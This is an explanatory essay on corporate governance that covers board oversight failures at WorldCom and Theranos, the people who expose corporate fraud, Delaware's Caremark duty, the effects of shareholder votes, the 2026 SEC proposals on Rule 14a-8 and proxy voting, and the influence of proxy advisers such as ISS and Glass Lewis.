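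Cynthia Cooper, who ran WorldCom's internal audit department, found the fraud in the spring of 2002. Her department reported to Sullivan in most respects and had not usually examined the accounts. When her team looked into spending on equipment, Sullivan asked her to delay the audit until the third quarter, but she carried on. Her colleague Gene Morse got into the computerised journal and quickly found the entries because they were huge, round sums. The controller, David Myers, then admitted that he had nothing to support them.

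Cooper took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the audit committee, who encouraged her to continue and refused Sullivan's request for a delay. Sullivan defended his accounting to the directors. Some who were not accountants found his reasons plausible, and some suspected that the new auditor, KPMG, did not understand the industry. KPMG's partner still disagreed with him, Andersen withdrew its approval of the 2001 accounts, and the board fired Sullivan. Without a second expert to contradict him, Sullivan might well have persuaded the directors.

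The investigation looks fairly independent. Nicholas Katzenbach, a former US attorney general, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) that none of the investigation's three members had any connection with WorldCom in the late 1990s. But they could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan, Myers or anyone from Andersen, so they left open how much Ebbers knew. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2005, after Sullivan testified against him.

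### Theranos and its founder

Theranos claimed that a machine it had invented could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2018. According to the commission's complaint, Theranos used its own machine for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered, and ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified. Holmes had also told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, when the company took in little more than $100,000. Theranos raised over $700 million by making such claims. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations, but in January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

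Theranos's board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, as well as a former defence secretary and the retired general James Mattis. Two directors had medical training, but no director had made a career in laboratory testing. Mattis testified at Holmes's trial that he had not known how much the company relied on other manufacturers' machines.

A Theranos director without a science degree could have checked the company's main claim by sending one blood sample to Theranos and another from the same person to an ordinary laboratory. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, did this with his own blood, and the two sets of results disagreed.

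Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) reports that an earlier Theranos board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive after two executives warned directors in 2008 that her sales forecasts were exaggerated. She changed the directors' minds in a meeting of about two hours, and then got rid of the two executives. In late 2013, the company gave each of her shares 100 votes, which left her with about 99% of the total and the power to replace any director who opposed her. Shultz later testified that the board never took votes because they would have been pointless.

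Two young laboratory workers, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, concluded that the tests were unreliable. Tyler told his grandfather, George Shultz, who believed Holmes instead. The two workers then complained to regulators and talked to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015. Federal inspectors found serious faults in the laboratory, and Theranos withdrew tens of thousands of test results. It closed in 2018.

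### Which changes would have helped?

The usual proposals for better boards would have worked at some of these companies and not at others.

| Change | Enron | WorldCom | Theranos |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert directors | Little use, since the board already had experts | Might have questioned the steady line costs | Might have tested the machine, but Holmes could have replaced them |
| More power to dismiss executives | Little use, since the board had the power | Little use, for the same reason | Essential after 2013 |
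| Direct contact with lower-level staff | Watkins and others had doubts | Accounting staff knew about the entries | Laboratory staff knew about the tests |

The last row is the most promising, because employees at all three companies knew or suspected the truth before the board did. Contact between directors and employees is not enough on its own, since George Shultz dismissed his grandson's warnings about Theranos. Employees also have to believe that directors will protect them. Accounting staff at WorldCom expected to lose their jobs if they objected, and they would have had little reason to expect protection from a board that was lending the chief executive hundreds of millions of dollars.

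The rules on independent directors that followed Enron and WorldCom dealt with only part of the problem. Several Enron directors, or organisations they worked for, received money from the company, and the new rules would have covered some of these ties. But friendly relations and trust in apparently brilliant executives probably mattered more.

### Who detects fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who had exposed each one. No single group dominated. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. Shareholders played almost no part, as rational apathy would predict.

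Employees come across fraud at work, while a journalist or a regulator has to go looking for it. But employees take a large risk by reporting it. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and his co-authors could identify the employee who reported the fraud, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

Offering employees money to report fraud seems to help expose it. People who report fraud against the US government can claim a share of what it recovers, and these rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees detected 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways; for example, its frauds may be easier for junior staff to see. Still, the gap is large and suggests a board could learn more by rewarding and protecting informants than by reading longer reports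 from executives.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware law requires directors to make some effort to learn of wrongdoing. In 1963, the state's Supreme Court held that directors need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had reason for suspicion. Chancellor William Allen took a stricter view in *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems.

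The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they don't try to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. The court treated such a breach as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot exempt directors from damages for it. But shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Allen had called this possibly the hardest kind of claim to win in company law.

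For years, judges dismissed nearly all these cases early. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems to it. The company had obeyed food regulations and managers had discussed safety among themselves, but the court held that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself needed a way to learn about safety problems.

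Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to the aircraft maker Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. Zurn allowed the claim to proceed. The judges in both cases had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and both cases settled without a trial.

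This duty suits nonexpert directors, who can require regular safety reports without knowing how to build an aircraft. But it is easier to enforce against a board with no system than against one with a bad system. Enron had an audit committee, outside auditors and a list of controls, so shareholders would have had to prove that its directors knowingly ignored warnings. WorldCom's directors received hardly any warnings. A board can protect itself legally by holding regular reviews, even if each lasts 15 minutes and relies on a one-page list.

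Directors almost never pay damages themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid with their own money. In two of them, ten Enron directors paid $13 million in total and twelve WorldCom directors paid nearly $25 million, both under federal securities law rather than the *Caremark* duty. Insurers normally pay, as they did for the $237.5 million settlement over Boeing. Directors may still fear for their reputations.

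### How often do boards fail?

Studying famous collapses makes boards look worse than they are. Enron's directors could remember only two occasions on which anyone had dissented, but dissent is rare on ordinary boards too. Beresford and colleagues acknowledged that WorldCom's directors received about as much financial detail as directors of most well-run companies, and that their lack of contact with staff was not unusual.

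To learn whether passive boards cause trouble, we would need to know how common they are at honest companies. Suppose that fraud occurs at 5% of companies, that 90% of those companies have passive boards, and that 80% of honest companies do too. Someone who studied only the frauds would find a passive board nearly every time. But only 5.6% of companies with passive boards would have fraud, compared with 2.6% of those with active boards. Passivity would roughly double the risk, but most companies with passive boards would still be honest.

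The frauds we know about are also only some of those that occur. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared how often fraud emerged at these companies and at others. They estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light, and that around 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is debatable because they included Enron and WorldCom.

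Successful oversight leaves much less evidence than failed oversight. Jaedicke told the Senate that another board he sat on had considered letting a senior officer run an outside fund like Fastow's, and that he had been ready to support it. The plan did not go ahead, and no committee investigated why.

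## Do shareholder votes change what companies do?

Shareholders exposed hardly any of the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, and most shareholders had no good reason to look for fraud. Take an investor who owns $1 million of shares in a company worth $10 billion. If the right decision in a vote would raise the company's value by 1%, the investor would gain $10,000. But the investor's votes matter only if they decide the result. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, studying the question is worth $10 to this investor, and at most ten cents to someone with $10,000 of shares. Neither amount would pay for an hour spent reading the proxy statement, the document that explains what shareholders are voting on.

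Marks's small shareholder would not pay for a campaign against management, out of rational apathy. The investor here has no financial reason even to read about the issue, and will probably either not vote or follow someone's advice.

Index fund managers have enough votes to decide many results, but they keep very little of the gain when a company's value rises. A manager whose funds hold 8% of a $10 billion company has $800 million invested in it. A 1% rise in the share price earns the funds' investors $8 million. If the manager charges 0.05% a year, its own income rises by $4,000 a year. That might buy a day or two of an analyst's time, and the manager holds shares in thousands of companies.

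### How often do shareholders refuse?

Shareholders approve nearly everything boards ask for. In 2026, directors of companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers almost the whole US stock market, received an average of 95% of the votes, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026). Companies must also hold regular "say on pay" votes, which are non-binding votes on executives' pay. Average support was 92% in the Russell 3000 and 90.9% in the S&P 500 early in the season, according to the Forum's *Director Elections* (2026).

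Shareholders rarely vote down executive pay or directors. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counted six failures in 1,108 pay votes up to 21 May, and 18 directors at 14 companies who did not get a majority. Even these directors may have kept their seats, because under Delaware's default rule an unopposed candidate needs only one vote. Where companies have adopted a stricter test, the board can often refuse the resignation of a director who fails it.

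Proposals from shareholders do much worse. They averaged 27.9% support in 2026, up from 24.3% the year before, according to Randall's *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026). The Forum's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that the only ones to win a majority by July concerned governance matters, such as shareholders' rights and board structure. Environmental and social proposals, and proposals from opponents of such causes, drew far less support, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

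Percentages of votes cast also leave out shareholders who did not vote. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that about a third of the votes cast at Goldman Sachs in 2025 opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, the strongest protest over pay in the bank's history. Holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. A third of the remaining three-quarters is also a quarter, so about as many shares were not voted as were voted against the bonuses.

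### What happens after a protest

Approval rates for shareholder votes are as hard to interpret as those for board votes. For example, shareholders often withdraw a proposal once the company agrees to part of it, and approval rates don't count those successes. Better evidence comes from what companies do before an election and after an embarrassing result.

In *The Power of Shareholder Votes* (2019), Reena Aggarwal, Sandeep Dahiya and Nagpurnanand Prabhala studied uncontested director elections. Even when directors won easily, those who drew more opposition were more likely to leave the board afterwards, and those who stayed tended to move to less important positions.

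*Do Director Elections Matter?* (2018), by Vyacheslav Fos, Kai Li and Margarita Tsoutsoura, found that boards tied the dismissal of chief executives more closely to performance when their directors were nearer to their next election. The election calendar is mostly fixed in advance, so differences between companies do not easily explain this. Directors seem to behave differently before an election even when they are almost certain to win. This is some of the best evidence that shareholders influence boards without voting directors out.

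The evidence on pay is weaker. Nearly all companies that suffered a bad pay vote consulted their investors and then got more than 80% support the next year, according to the Forum's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. But some of that recovery would have happened anyway, because a vote often goes badly over one unusual award that the company may not have planned to repeat. A better explanation of the same pay may also have satisfied investors.

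Boards can ignore most shareholder proposals, even those that win a majority, because the votes are usually advisory. Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and Stephen Stubben found in *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (2010) that boards had become much more willing to carry out majority-supported proposals by 2004, but still carried out fewer than half. Outside directors whose boards carried them out were less likely to lose their seats.

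### Management and the close votes

If nobody could predict or influence the exact count, a proposal would be about as likely to win with 50.5% as to lose with 49.5%. Yair Listokin tested this in *Management Always Wins the Close Ones* (2008), using proposals that management had put to shareholders. Narrow wins were far more common than narrow losses, to a degree that chance could not explain. As a hypothetical example, if 40 votes finished within a point of the threshold and each was a coin toss, management would win at least 36 of them only about once in 11 million tries.

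Management can get this result without falsifying anything, because most votes arrive by proxy before the meeting and the company can follow the running total. If it is slightly behind, it can telephone large shareholders, postpone the meeting or withdraw the proposal. It has no reason to do this when it is well ahead or hopelessly behind. Careful choice of proposals cannot explain the pattern, because nobody can forecast a vote to within a percentage point months ahead. Some of the missing losses may be votes that management cancelled, which would be less troubling than votes it turned around.

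Listokin's finding bears on the best-known attempt to measure the effects of shareholder votes, *The Vote Is Cast* (2012) by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe. The paper compared shareholders' governance proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. A company where 51% of votes favoured a proposal should be much like one where 49% did, so any later difference is probably due to the vote. A narrow pass raised the share price by 1.3% on the day of the vote, and adopting a proposal added about 2.8% to the company's value (McRitchie's *Lobby Day*, 2026, also cites these figures). The second figure is higher because passing an advisory vote makes adoption more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Companies where proposals passed went on to make fewer acquisitions and invest less, and their long-term performance improved.

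The comparison fails if management can sway close votes. Listokin had studied management's proposals, but Laurent Bach and Daniel Metzger found in *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (2019) that management also wins close votes on shareholders' proposals much more often than it loses them. The proposals that just passed may therefore be ones that managers did not fight hard, perhaps because they did not mind the change. Investors might have welcomed these proposals more than ones that management hated. The share price evidence still suggests that some governance votes have effects, but 2.8% is too precise a figure to rely on.

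### The proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8

Rule 14a-8, a federal rule dating from 1942, lets American shareholders put proposals to each other cheaply. It requires a company to include a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its own proxy materials. A shareholder can qualify with as little as $2,000 of shares held for three years. Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a matter at the meeting if state law and the bylaws allowed it, but most votes would already have arrived by proxy. Anyone who wanted those votes would have to pay for a campaign, and rational apathy makes that a bad investment.

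On 16 September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to abolish the rule. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argued that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. He thinks the states should decide, and that the federal rule has crowded out their company law. States now compete to attract companies, so they would have a reason to design sensible rules. The SEC (2026) added that many of the original reasons for the rule have not held up or have become less compelling. It estimates that abolition would save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal.

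McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. One of his examples is proxy access, which lets qualifying shareholders list their own board candidates on the company's ballot. It spread from six companies to about 800, and a study by SEC staff found that share prices rose by about half a percent on its announcement. He also warns that the matter would depend on bylaws, which boards can often change without asking shareholders. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report fears of a "race to bottom" between states. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies restrict proposals to holders of at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares.

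A second change would make abolition more significant. The SEC would let management vote a shareholder's proxy as it saw fit on proposals that come to a vote at the meeting without appearing on the company's proxy card, unless that shareholder ticked a box to forbid it. Atkins presents this as an improvement because shareholders currently cannot opt out where a company has such authority. But the change would also extend the authority to cases where the proposer has campaigned for enough votes, which it does not now cover. Shareholders who do not read the proxy statement will rarely tick the box, so management would usually decide how their shares are voted on these proposals.

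The legal argument for abolition does not depend on whether proposals are useful, and courts may have to settle it. The economic argument looks weak. If a narrow pass really adds 1.3% to a company's value, one such vote at a $10 billion company is worth $130 million, more than three times the SEC's estimate of the annual savings. That doesn't justify every proposal, since most fail by a wide margin and the 1.3% figure covers only governance proposals. But it does suggest that counting only the costs leaves out a larger benefit. Comments closed on 20 November, and the SEC could make its final decision before the 2027 season of annual meetings.

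### How much do investors read?

Large investors could make up for small shareholders' apathy if they studied the issues themselves. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (2021), by Peter Iliev, Jonathan Kalodimos and Michelle Lowry, examines whether they do. The SEC logs visits to the website where it publishes companies' filings. The researchers matched visitors' internet addresses to investment firms to see which firms had opened a company's governance documents before its shareholder meeting.

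Investors did more research where they had more to gain from it, such as at large companies and before contentious meetings. Those that had done the research were less likely to follow standard recommendations when they voted. This is sensible for investors with limited time, but it means that many ordinary votes get little scrutiny from anyone, and that investors will probably not look into a problem nobody has noticed yet.

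The record can overcount readers, because an investor may open a document without reading it, and undercount them, because an investor can get the same document from a data service or the company's own website. Many investors also pay ISS or Glass Lewis to read the documents for them.

### Do index funds monitor?

Unlike investors who pick stocks, an index fund can't sell a badly run company while it stays in the index, so the fund has a long-term interest in good management but no easy way to profit from it. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst argued that index managers spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too much to executives. Managers spend little because they keep only a small share of the gain, and because rivals that track the same index get the same rise in value without paying for it. Managers defer because executives help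 choose who runs their company's retirement plan, and because open conflict could lead politicians to restrict such large shareholders. Bebchuk and Hirst noted that the Big Three had teams of at most a few dozen people for thousands of companies. They looked through a decade of shareholder proposals and found none from any of the three.

Davidson Heath, Daniele Macciocchi, Roni Michaely and Matthew Ringgenberg found in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022) that index funds were less likely than actively managed funds to vote against management on contentious governance issues. They found no evidence that index funds made up for this through effective private talks. Companies that gained index investors ended up with less independent boards and pay less closely tied to performance.

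Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim had found nearly the opposite in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016). In their data, more ownership by passive funds led to more independent directors and fewer defences against takeovers. Both groups compared companies on either side of the border between two stock indexes, the Russell 1000 for the largest companies and the Russell 2000 for the next largest. A company near the top of the lower index receives more money from index funds than a similar company near the bottom of the higher one, because it makes up a larger share of its index. Researchers disagree about how to pick comparable companies on each side, and the choice affects the results. The evidence on how funds vote avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight than either group's evidence on boards.

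Other critics think Bebchuk and Hirst underestimate index managers' incentives. Jonathan Lewellen and Katharina Lewellen calculated in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (2022) that the average institution earned an extra $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1%. Their figure is much higher than $4,000, partly because many institutions charge more than index funds do and because it includes fees on the new money that good performance attracts. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argued in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019) that index funds also compete for savers, mainly with actively managed funds. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock added in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that the largest index managers still have more reason to vote well than almost any other shareholder. If an index manager has a one-in-ten chance of deciding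 a vote worth $4,000 to it, its expected gain is $400, compared with $10 for the investor with $1 million.

Index managers do have good reason to develop general rules. A policy that every director should face election each year takes little more effort to apply to 500 companies than to one. If it raised the value of 500 companies like the one in the example by 1% each, the manager would earn an extra $2 million a year. Deciding whether one of those companies should build a factory would still be worth only $4,000. This may partly explain why governance proposals pass while others fail. It also limits how much these investors can contribute as overseers, because they can enforce good procedure everywhere but seldom know enough to judge a particular company's strategy.

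### Giving savers the vote

Pass-through voting lets savers influence how an index fund votes. In Vanguard's programme, a saver picks one of five policies, and the fund votes the saver's portion of its shares under that policy. More than 900 American funds offered some form of pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 the year before, according to Randall.

Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors took part in 2026, six times as many as in 2025. The table shows the policies they picked, weighted by the value of their holdings. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) describes what each policy does.

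| Policy | How it votes | Share of choices in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company board-aligned | As the company's own board recommends | 38% |
| Fund policy | As the fund's trustees have decided | 28% |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | Against environmental and social proposals unless they directly help revenue | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | For better disclosure and control of environmental, social and governance risks | 12% |
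| Mirror voting | In about the same proportions as other shareholders | 1% |

The most popular choice was to let the board decide. A saver who picks it agrees in advance to the directors' re-election and to whatever pay they propose. That is reasonable for someone who trusts boards and has no time to study them. But if most shareholders voted this way, directors could not lose, and elections would no longer influence them. The board-aligned policy's share has risen from 17% in 2023, but this may not reflect a shift in opinion, because Vanguard has since added many funds and changed the options.

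These choices also come from only about 2% of the roughly 22 million investors who Vanguard says were eligible. Participants held $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets, and those who chose the board-aligned policy held only about 1.4% of the total. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 85% of 914 investors in a survey Vanguard commissioned said it was important for managers to consider their preferences. Choosing a policy takes a few minutes, but for most savers the expected benefit is worth less than that time, and many have probably never heard of the programme.

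Savers who do choose seem to be guided partly by their values. About 39% of participants under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Younger savers probably don't know more about the companies than older ones, but they know what they want companies to do. Hart and Zingales thought this kind of knowledge gave shareholders a claim to authority.

### Permission not to vote

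The SEC went further in early December 2026, when it confirmed in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* that a firm managing an index fund or similar portfolio does not have to vote the shares. The firm and its client can agree that the firm will never vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. The firm can also use pass-through or mirror voting. The client must give informed consent, and a firm that accepts the power to vote must still investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information.

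The case for this rests on index managers' incentives. Research costs money, and Atkins asked in a speech whether it fits a low-cost strategy that copies an index, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Dorothy Lund's *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018) argued that votes from funds with so little reason to be informed can outweigh votes from investors who have studied the company. The case against is that a manager that stops voting saves its own money, while savers lose whatever its oversight was worth to them. In the earlier example, savers stand to gain $8 million from a good decision and the manager only $4,000 a year, so the manager may well give up a vote that savers would want it to use.

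The effect of the guidance depends on what replaces the index funds' votes. Suppose that index funds hold 20% of a company's shares, and that 95% of their votes support a pay plan but only 45% of everyone else's do. The plan passes with 55% of the vote. Under mirror voting, the funds would vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so support would fall to 45% and the plan would fail. So if Heath and his co-authors are right that index funds are easier on management than active funds, mirror voting could make executives more accountable to the other shareholders.

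A powerful insider could gain more influence if index funds split their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. If the funds held 20% of the shares, an executive who owned another 20% would in effect control 25% of the votes, and more if many small shareholders didn't vote.

Not voting can leave a shareholder meeting without a quorum or make a merger harder to approve. A quorum is the minimum number of shares that must be represented for the meeting to be valid. The guidance cites an estimate by Edwin Hu, Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy that about 3% of meetings would fall short if index funds did not take part. Funds could avoid this by abstaining, because abstentions count towards the quorum. But a merger needs a majority of all outstanding shares, so abstaining and not voting both have the effect of a vote against. If funds holding 20% of the shares did either, a merger would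 need support from more than 62.5% of the remaining shares.

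## What happens when shareholders rely on proxy advisers?

Few investors gain enough from a vote to justify studying it, but American regulators have long encouraged professional money managers to vote anyway. In a 1988 letter about the cosmetics company Avon, the Labor Department wrote that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them for the sole benefit of the plan's members. The SEC applied a similar principle to investment managers in 2003. The industry came to treat this as a duty to vote on everything, according to *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech by the SEC's director of investment management.

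A manager with shares in thousands of companies can research each vote or buy research and voting recommendations from a proxy adviser. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, has more than 3,000 clients, and Glass Lewis, which entered the market in 2003, has about 1,300 (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026, *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors*). Together they have over 90% of the American market. Analysing a company costs about the same however many clients buy the analysis, which favours large advisers. The SEC's staff also helped the business grow by indicating, in letters it has since withdrawn, that managers with a conflict of interest could avoid the problem by handing their votes to an adviser. Daly concedes that the SEC was slow to react when managers began handing over ordinary votes too.

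### From recommendation to vote

ISS and Glass Lewis write general guidelines, apply them to each company's proxy statement and send clients a recommendation on every item. A client can also have the adviser's system fill in its ballots and submit them unless someone at the client intervenes. Critics call this robo-voting when nobody at the client looks at the recommendations. According to the ACCF, a free-market think tank, companies often complain that large numbers of votes arrive as soon as the recommendations appear.

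Lux and colleagues cite Paul Rose's finding that 114 institutions, with $5 trillion in assets, agreed with ISS or Glass Lewis on at least 99.5% of items in 2020. This is weaker evidence of robo-voting than it looks, because about 95% of items are routine and nearly everyone agrees on them. An investor who studied every contentious item and overruled the adviser on one in ten would still agree with the adviser on 99.5% of all items.

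Many clients also tell the adviser what to recommend. In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2024) found that about 80% of funds receive customised advice. A fund might instruct its adviser to oppose any director who sits on more than four boards. Automatic voting then carries out a decision the fund made in advance.

General rules work badly in unusual cases. In 2004, the advisers recommended withholding votes from Warren Buffett, a director of Coca-Cola, because businesses owned by his company, Berkshire Hathaway, had deals with Coca-Cola. Fortune's *Do proxy advisers hurt your returns* (2014) quotes a fund manager who found this laughable. Berkshire was Coca-Cola's largest shareholder, so Buffett had more reason than almost anyone to want the company well run.

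### Influence or agreement?

In 2010 and 2011, American companies' pay plans won an average of 93.2% of the vote when ISS supported them and 68.9% when it did not. ISS has argued that such gaps do not prove influence, because many investors share its principles and would have voted the same way without its advice. A bad pay plan could prompt both ISS's negative recommendation and shareholders' votes against it.

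Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, separated the two explanations using a rule that ISS applied in those years. ISS examined a company's pay in depth only if its shareholder returns over both one and three years were below its industry's median. Companies just below this cut-off are much like companies just above it, but only those below got the extra scrutiny. In Malenko and Shen's plots, the chance of a negative recommendation was about 20 percentage points higher just below the cut-off, and average support was about 5 points lower. Since that drop in the average came from only the additional 20 companies in every 100 that received a negative recommendation, each of those recommendations must have reduced support by about 25 points.

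Malenko and Shen's formal estimates of the drop in support were also about 25 points. The drop at the cut-off disappeared when ISS stopped using the rule in 2012, so investors had not been applying the same test independently. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only 403 votes, and it covers only pay votes at companies near the median. But it almost matches the simple gap of 24 points, which suggests that independent agreement with ISS explained little of that gap. Malenko and Shen suggest this may be because large investors study the particular company while ISS applies general rules, so the two can reach different conclusions.

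Investors differ in how closely they follow ISS. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that funds relied on ISS less if they were larger, held bigger stakes or traded less often. These funds have the most to gain from doing their own research. The largest managers often reject ISS's advice. Lux and colleagues cite figures from a co-founder of BlackRock for the 2016 and 2017 seasons, when ISS backed over 70% of shareholder proposals and four of the largest managers backed between 14% and 33%.

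Lux and colleagues also cite a comparison with individual investors, who mostly do not see ISS's reports. When ISS opposed management, institutions' support fell by 51 percentage points and individuals' by only 2. They conclude that institutions must be following ISS, because otherwise individuals would have turned against the same proposals. This reasoning assumes that individuals had studied the proposals, which is unlikely given rational apathy. Malenko and Shen's evidence is better because it does not depend on what other investors know.

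### Pay plans written for the adviser

Pay plans usually pass even when ISS opposes them. In Malenko and Shen's sample, all 1,764 plans that ISS supported passed, and so did 227 of the 256 that it opposed. The votes are also only advisory, but boards dislike large protest votes. In *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors* (2013), Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and David Oesch found that when at least 30% of votes went against an American company's pay plan, the company changed its pay policies more than 70% of the time.

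ISS may oppose the directors on the pay committee, or even the whole board, if a pay plan gets less than 70% support and the company does not respond adequately. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies near a voting threshold that triggers an ISS review of how they deal with shareholders. The companies that came under review quickly increased their contact with shareholders, and the increase lasted.

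Other companies change their pay plans before the vote. David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal found in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015) that many companies adopted pay features they knew the advisers favoured, to avoid a negative recommendation. The prospect of a vote does influence these companies, but ISS and Glass Lewis largely decide what changes they make.

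Share prices fell on average when companies made these changes, so investors seem to have preferred the old plans. They may also have taken the sudden change as a sign that the board expected trouble. James Copland of the Manhattan Institute, another free-market think tank, reviewed the research and concluded that advisers' influence on pay generally harms shareholders, while their advice in contested board elections helps shareholders. A likely reason is that contested elections are rare enough for advisers to study each one, whereas they must review thousands of pay plans every spring.

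### How good advice can make votes worse

Even an honest adviser who knows more than any shareholder can lead shareholders to make worse decisions. Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, show this with a model in which all shareholders want the same thing. A proposal is equally likely to raise or lower the company's value, and the majority decides. Each shareholder can pay to research the proposal, pay a fee for the adviser's recommendation, or stay uninformed and vote at random.

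Shareholders who follow a proxy adviser all make the same mistake when the adviser is wrong, while the mistakes of shareholders who do their own research differ and tend to cancel out in the count. Each shareholder's vote matters only if the others are evenly split, so when choosing between the adviser and their own research, they compare accuracy and cost and ignore the benefit that an independent opinion would bring to everyone else.

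Malenko and Malenko's 2016 draft gives an example with 35 equal shareholders. A shareholder's own research is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of what that shareholder stands to gain or lose. The adviser is right 75% of the time. The table shows how often the majority decides correctly, calculated from the model's formulas, when the adviser charges the fee that earns it the most. It also adds a case in which the adviser is always right.

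| Situation | Shareholders who do research | Shareholders who buy advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 45% | None | 79% |
| Adviser right 75% of the time | None | 21% | 70% |
| Adviser always right | None | 17% | 84% |

In the second row, the adviser is more accurate than any shareholder's own research, but its presence makes the decision worse. Shareholders stop doing their own research, and most stay uninformed because they would rather not pay for the advice. Even a perfect adviser raises the decision's accuracy by only five points, because it earns the most by charging a high fee that few shareholders will pay.

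Reformers often want more competition to bring fees down. Malenko and Malenko warn that cheaper advice can do harm if it is mediocre, because it may lead more investors to stop doing their own research. Competition also doesn't guarantee advice that suits each client. In the model in *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025), competing advisers tailor their advice to the average investor. Suppose a proposal costs $1 a share and benefits society by $3 a share. If 60% of investors care only about money and 40% count the social benefit in full, the average investor values that benefit at $1.20 a share. An adviser who tailors advice to the average investor would recommend the proposal, even though the 60% would reject it if fully informed.

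Malenko and Malenko's result depends on investors doing research when they have no adviser. If they would do none, even mediocre advice is an improvement. In *Other People's Votes*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) think that investors without advice would mostly defer to management, which fits the evidence that investors rarely look into ordinary votes. Nadya Malenko, one of the three, also co-wrote the model.

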